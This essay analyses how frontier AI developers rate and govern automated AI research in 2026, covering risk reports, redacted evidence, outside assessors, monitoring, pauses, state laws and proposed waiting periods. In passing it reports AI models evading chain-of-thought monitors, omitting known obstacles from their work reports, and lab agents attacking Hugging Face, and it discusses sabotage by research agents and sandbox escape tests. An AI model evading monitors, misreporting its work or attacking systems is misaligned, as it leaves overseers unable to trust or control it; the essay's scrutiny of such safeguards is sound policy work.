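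The companies have a financial interest in how their models are rated, but it can favor either a lower or a higher rating. A lower rating can save a developer the cost and delay of stronger safeguards, while a higher one can make its product look impressive. Signs of rapid progress might have attracted investors to Anthropic's planned share sale, or put off those who feared new restrictions. We therefore can't assume that self-certification always produces ratings that are too low. thezvi credits OpenAI for rating GPT-6.2 Astra High instead of finding a way to avoid that rating.

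A more constant problem is that the company uses its own judgment wherever the evidence is unclear. It decides whether two extra bugs on a debugging test are enough, how far to discount a staff survey and which baseline to use. Each choice may be sensible, but a company that would rather not cross a threshold can make several sensible choices that all favor that result. The company also controls how it presents the result. According to thezvi, OpenAI changed the wording of the self-improvement section of the GPT-6.2 card on launch day, in his paraphrase from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". The change didn't affect the rating, and OpenAI publishes a change log with the card.

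Outside evaluators can limit this discretion. For GPT-6.2, at least two outside organisations tested biological capabilities and two more tested cyber capabilities, but the five self-improvement tests that thezvi lists are all OpenAI's. One of the biology evaluators, Sequitur Research, disagreed sharply with OpenAI's results, and an outside evaluation of self-improvement might have differed as much.

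Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help to choose the company's board, can provide such a check by requesting an outside review of a Risk Report. thezvi notes that the trust had not done so for the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed that report anyway, but METR depends on AI companies for access. Both of its reviews show that it is willing to criticise them, but a company can decline to invite a critic back, which it could not do with a reviewer appointed by the trust or by a government.

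Courts may also become involved. In November, Californian non-profit organisations filed a complaint against seven legal entities belonging to five groups of AI developers. EconoTimes reports that they want a court to stop the developers building or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. Under the second order, whether research was legal would depend on how much people remained involved in it, whatever rating a company had given its model.

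### Redacted evidence

Outside review helps the public less when the reviewer can't publish its reasons. METR published a table of the important kinds of evidence it saw at Anthropic, showing which ones it could discuss. But according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German, some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

METR concluded that its report did not make the evidence transparent, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a more serious problem. A single trustworthy reader would have been almost enough if the evidence had been clear, but other economists and AI researchers might have reached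 different conclusions from these records.

McCandlish defended the redactions on grounds of commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping rivals go faster. The danger is a serious reason, because if Anthropic has found a way of using Claude that doubles the pace of research, publishing it could double the pace elsewhere. But this reason also suits the company, and an outsider can't tell which redactions protect the public and which protect Anthropic's lead. The argument is strongest for specific methods. It is much weaker for the figures that a verdict needs, such as AI's estimated share of the acceleration under different assumptions, because a rival would learn little from them about how to speed up its own research.

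Anthropic could reduce the problem without revealing methods that rivals could copy. It could let a second team, with no connection to METR, examine the same records and publish its own estimate without conferring with METR. Even without seeing the evidence, the public would learn something useful from whether the two teams agreed that AI's effect was above the threshold. Anthropic could also release the redacted sections after a year or so, when rivals would probably have found most of the methods. That would be too late to affect the verdict on the current models, but it would show whether METR's judgement had deserved the trust the public had to place in it.

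## What must happen when a threshold is reached?

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and still released it. Restricting access to a model is a large part of the defence against biological weapons, because withholding it from the public keeps it from nearly everyone who might misuse it. Public release matters much less for the risk from AI research, because a company that withholds a model can still use it immediately to develop the next one, and its staff have the chips, code and training data that most customers lack.

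Limits on release still help a little, because they make it harder for rivals to use the model in their own research or to train a cheaper copy on its answers (distillation). OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2, according to thezvi. But tight limits also widen the gap between what a company can use and what everyone else can, which adds to the risk of one developer getting far ahead. The most important safeguards therefore have to cover internal deployment.

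### Matching the safeguard to the danger

A company can protect a model's weights from theft by encrypting them, giving very few people access and isolating the machines that store them. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports encrypting checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and isolating its development systems more strictly. These measures do little against a misaligned model that the company already uses internally and allows to edit its code.

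To catch sabotage by such a model, a company needs other AI systems, and sometimes people, to monitor the research agents' actions and written reasoning and flag anything that looks like tampering. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A company with enough chips for 120 agents could therefore run only 100 monitored ones. If agents did all the research, and λ were 0.4 as in the *GATE* model, software progress would slow by about 7%. That seems a small slowdown to accept for a chance of catching sabotage.

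A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It guards against misplaced confidence, because a critic can attack each step. For example, Apollo Research is to assess four claims about OpenAI's models, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert controls.
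- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

If the last claim is false because a model can plan sabotage without writing the plan out, the claim about internal use also loses much of its support, since monitors may have missed sabotage attempts. A company with only a list of passed tests might not notice that the two claims are connected.

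A halt is meant for cases where progress is too fast for the other safeguards to keep up. Suppose a company needs two months to examine and secure each new model. That is manageable if it trains a new one every six months, but if it trains one every six weeks, the backlog grows and staff will be using models that nobody has finished examining. The company can hire more people or automate more of the checking, but if that isn't enough, it has to slow down.

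### What each company has promised

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. This sequence suits biological weapons better than AI research, where the danger begins with internal use. For self-improvement, OpenAI also requires strong security controls at High, which would help against theft. At Critical, it says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

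Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger security at its automation level than at its acceleration level. Version 3.0 also extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the framework's levels for advanced AI research. Reviewing internal deployment addresses the danger better than a rule about public release, though Google DeepMind decides what counts as large-scale and whether a safety case is good enough.

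Under its earlier policy, Anthropic tied each threshold to a standard of safeguards and promised to pause if it couldn't meet that standard. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its new policy relies on published plans for safeguards and regular Risk Reports, and the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that if one cautious company stops while three less cautious ones carry on, the dangerous model may arrive at about the same time, from a developer that takes fewer precautions. But the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a commitment that depends on a significant lead may never apply.

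OpenAI's framework has a similar escape clause. The company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### What OpenAI did for GPT-6.2 Astra

The GPT-6.2 system card, which thezvi quotes, covers much the same routes to sabotage as Clymer and colleagues, such as altering evaluation results and giving misleading accounts of experiments. It also covers agents that get hold of passwords or model weights. OpenAI says it responded with more monitoring for misaligned behaviour, stronger containment during training and testing, and better security.

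OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which came out the day after the system card, describes the wider process. A model begins in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no live internet access, while teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to find ways out. The new model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before customers can use it. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. For AI research, the review before internal deployment matters most, because a model can start to speed up its developer's work once it is deployed internally.

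But monitoring may be getting less reliable. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles the system card's example of misleading researchers about an experiment, although a model might omit a problem without intending to deceive. thezvi gives OpenAI some credit for its precautions but doesn't expect them to be enough when it matters most. OpenAI says it uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This works best if the layers fail for different reasons. A model that is better at both hacking and hiding its reasoning could weaken two layers at once.

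### Does OpenAI's higher line come too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Critical threshold is triggered too late and does not define the safeguards it requires.

The criticism that OpenAI's threshold comes too late is fair for the lagging indicator, a sustained fivefold speed-up in AI progress compared with 2024. If OpenAI started work on safeguards only then, and the work took the two years or more that Clymer and colleagues expect, the company would in that time make progress that would have taken at least ten years at the 2024 pace, unless it slowed down. The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, could come earlier, but OpenAI would have to recognise it.

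OpenAI can reply that High comes first and that it has already strengthened its safeguards there, but High covers a very wide range. A model only as useful as a good assistant gets the same rating as one that triples or quadruples the pace of progress, unless the second also qualifies as a superhuman scientist. A level between High and the next threshold, perhaps at twice the 2024 pace, would give OpenAI a fixed point at which to show that its safeguards had kept up.

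Leaving the safeguards undefined is more defensible. Nobody knows in detail how to secure a fully automated laboratory, and a list from April 2025 might have missed what OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack. A rule to halt until adequate safeguards exist can be strict, but the company decides what counts as adequate, and it does so while an expensive model is on hold. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cyber security, applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, and released the model. So a Critical rating for self-improvement wouldn't necessarily lead to a long halt.

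### Pauses in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down in recent months, though neither has said it did so because of a threshold for AI research. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for two weeks in the summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but continued smaller training runs so that staff could test the new safeguards. It paused again in late September after further incidents. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI resumed in October with stronger protections and with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

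On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei attributed the delay to a higher safety standard, not to any incident. He will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If no Chinese developer slowed down, the delay would use up roughly 12% to 23% of that lead.

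Anthropic therefore chose to do something its policy no longer required. This is some evidence against the view that competition makes every pause impossible. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although the company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks and the rise may have had other causes. A year-long halt would be a much harder test. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

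### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. METR was already working inside Anthropic, investigating the company's pace. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
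|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |
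| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

These are serious organisations with useful tasks, but thezvi argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. They can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, the company limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they know how such work goes, though they have a dispute with the company.

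Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. Assessors also need enough time. In the earlier investigation, three outside researchers had six days on site over three visits, and had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

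Apollo's agreement with OpenAI handles secrecy fairly well. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee says that staff routinely ignore a safeguard, the report might therefore never mention it, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

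All four assessments concern misaligned behaviour and the safeguards against it. METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but none of the published terms includes a similar estimate for OpenAI. Even if OpenAI's assessors found no sign of sabotage, the public could still be unsure whether the company was approaching its Critical threshold.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal deployment of their models. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. But the law defines a catastrophic risk by the scale of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. Doubling the speed of research isn't such a harm in itself, so a company can satisfy the law without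 disclosing how much its research has accelerated.

New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach as California's law but requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Neither law limits how far a company can automate AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework would codify both laws, along with Illinois' SB 315. That would extend the same reporting duties nationwide, but it wouldn't by itself limit automated research.

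The EU code of practice asks companies to consider self-improvement as a capability that could create risks, but automated research isn't one of its four named risks. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how it meets the EU code and California's law. But its self-improvement thresholds are in the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. So a regulator could probably enforce OpenAI's promises on cyber attacks more easily than its promise to halt at Critical self-improvement.

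IFP recommends that companies publish information about trends and risks in automated AI research. It also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage those risks. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would advise officials and companies, at least $84 million a year. IFP chose measures that would be worth having even if automated research never became dangerous. Reporting clearly meets that standard, because if companies regularly published their rate of progress and AI's estimated share of it, the public would depend less on a single investigation with most of its evidence redacted.

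### Proposals to slow the loop

In their July 2026 letter, employees asked for the tools to pace automated AI research, not for an immediate slowdown. IFP finds some support for their claim that companies are close to full automation, but says the case for serious risks and for pacing rests more on qualitative arguments. Under IFP's own version of pacing, companies would move resources out of a particular kind of automated research only once that research crossed a threshold.

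Amodei made a similar argument in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and proposed legislation based on it in a second essay on 30 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the second essay, Anthropic already bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

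A waiting period would have little effect while progress is slow, but a large effect if the feedback loop sped up. Suppose each model takes six months to build, and work on the next can't begin until the last one is available to help. A 14-day wait would add about 8% to the cycle, and a 90-day wait about half. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, a company with no waiting period could build about 12 generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about 8, and a 90-day wait to about 3. The older model could continue doing research during the wait, while leaving time to examine each new model before it helped build another.

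OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. It would limit how far AI can surpass human abilities, and raise the limit as safeguards and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its models, which makes sense given GPT-6.2 Astra's results. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability.

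OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining perplexity with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is serious because Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, and a limit based on perplexity alone could have missed that change.

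### Objections to pacing

Amodei himself considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. Slowing down raises the same worry to a lesser degree. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Google employee Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic waits 90 days and Google doesn't, Google gains an advantage. A US law would solve this problem between American companies, but not between the United States and China.

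An international agreement would need a way to check compliance, because without one neither the US nor China would have much reason to trust it. Inspectors can see a data centre from outside, but they can't see whether the models in it are designing their successors or answering customers' questions. IFP therefore recommends research on verification, including a fully verifiable data centre, and proposes using the US government's AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines. OpenAI also supports compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. None of these steps would make an agreement with China likely.

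Other critics worry about who would enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects rules for frontier laboratories to help the incumbents, which can afford the lawyers. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would spare most small companies, so it should do less to keep out newcomers than a licence for every developer. Le Pogam's concern about officials' discretion is harder to dismiss. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as accepting that interpreting its proposed standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", and OpenAI leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments should have.

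The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. OpenAI presents its outside assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already wanted more in June, when he asked for President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing for the risks of automated AI research. Voluntary measures are quicker to change as companies learn more, and they avoid creating a powerful regulator before anyone knows how to measure acceleration well. However, a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.
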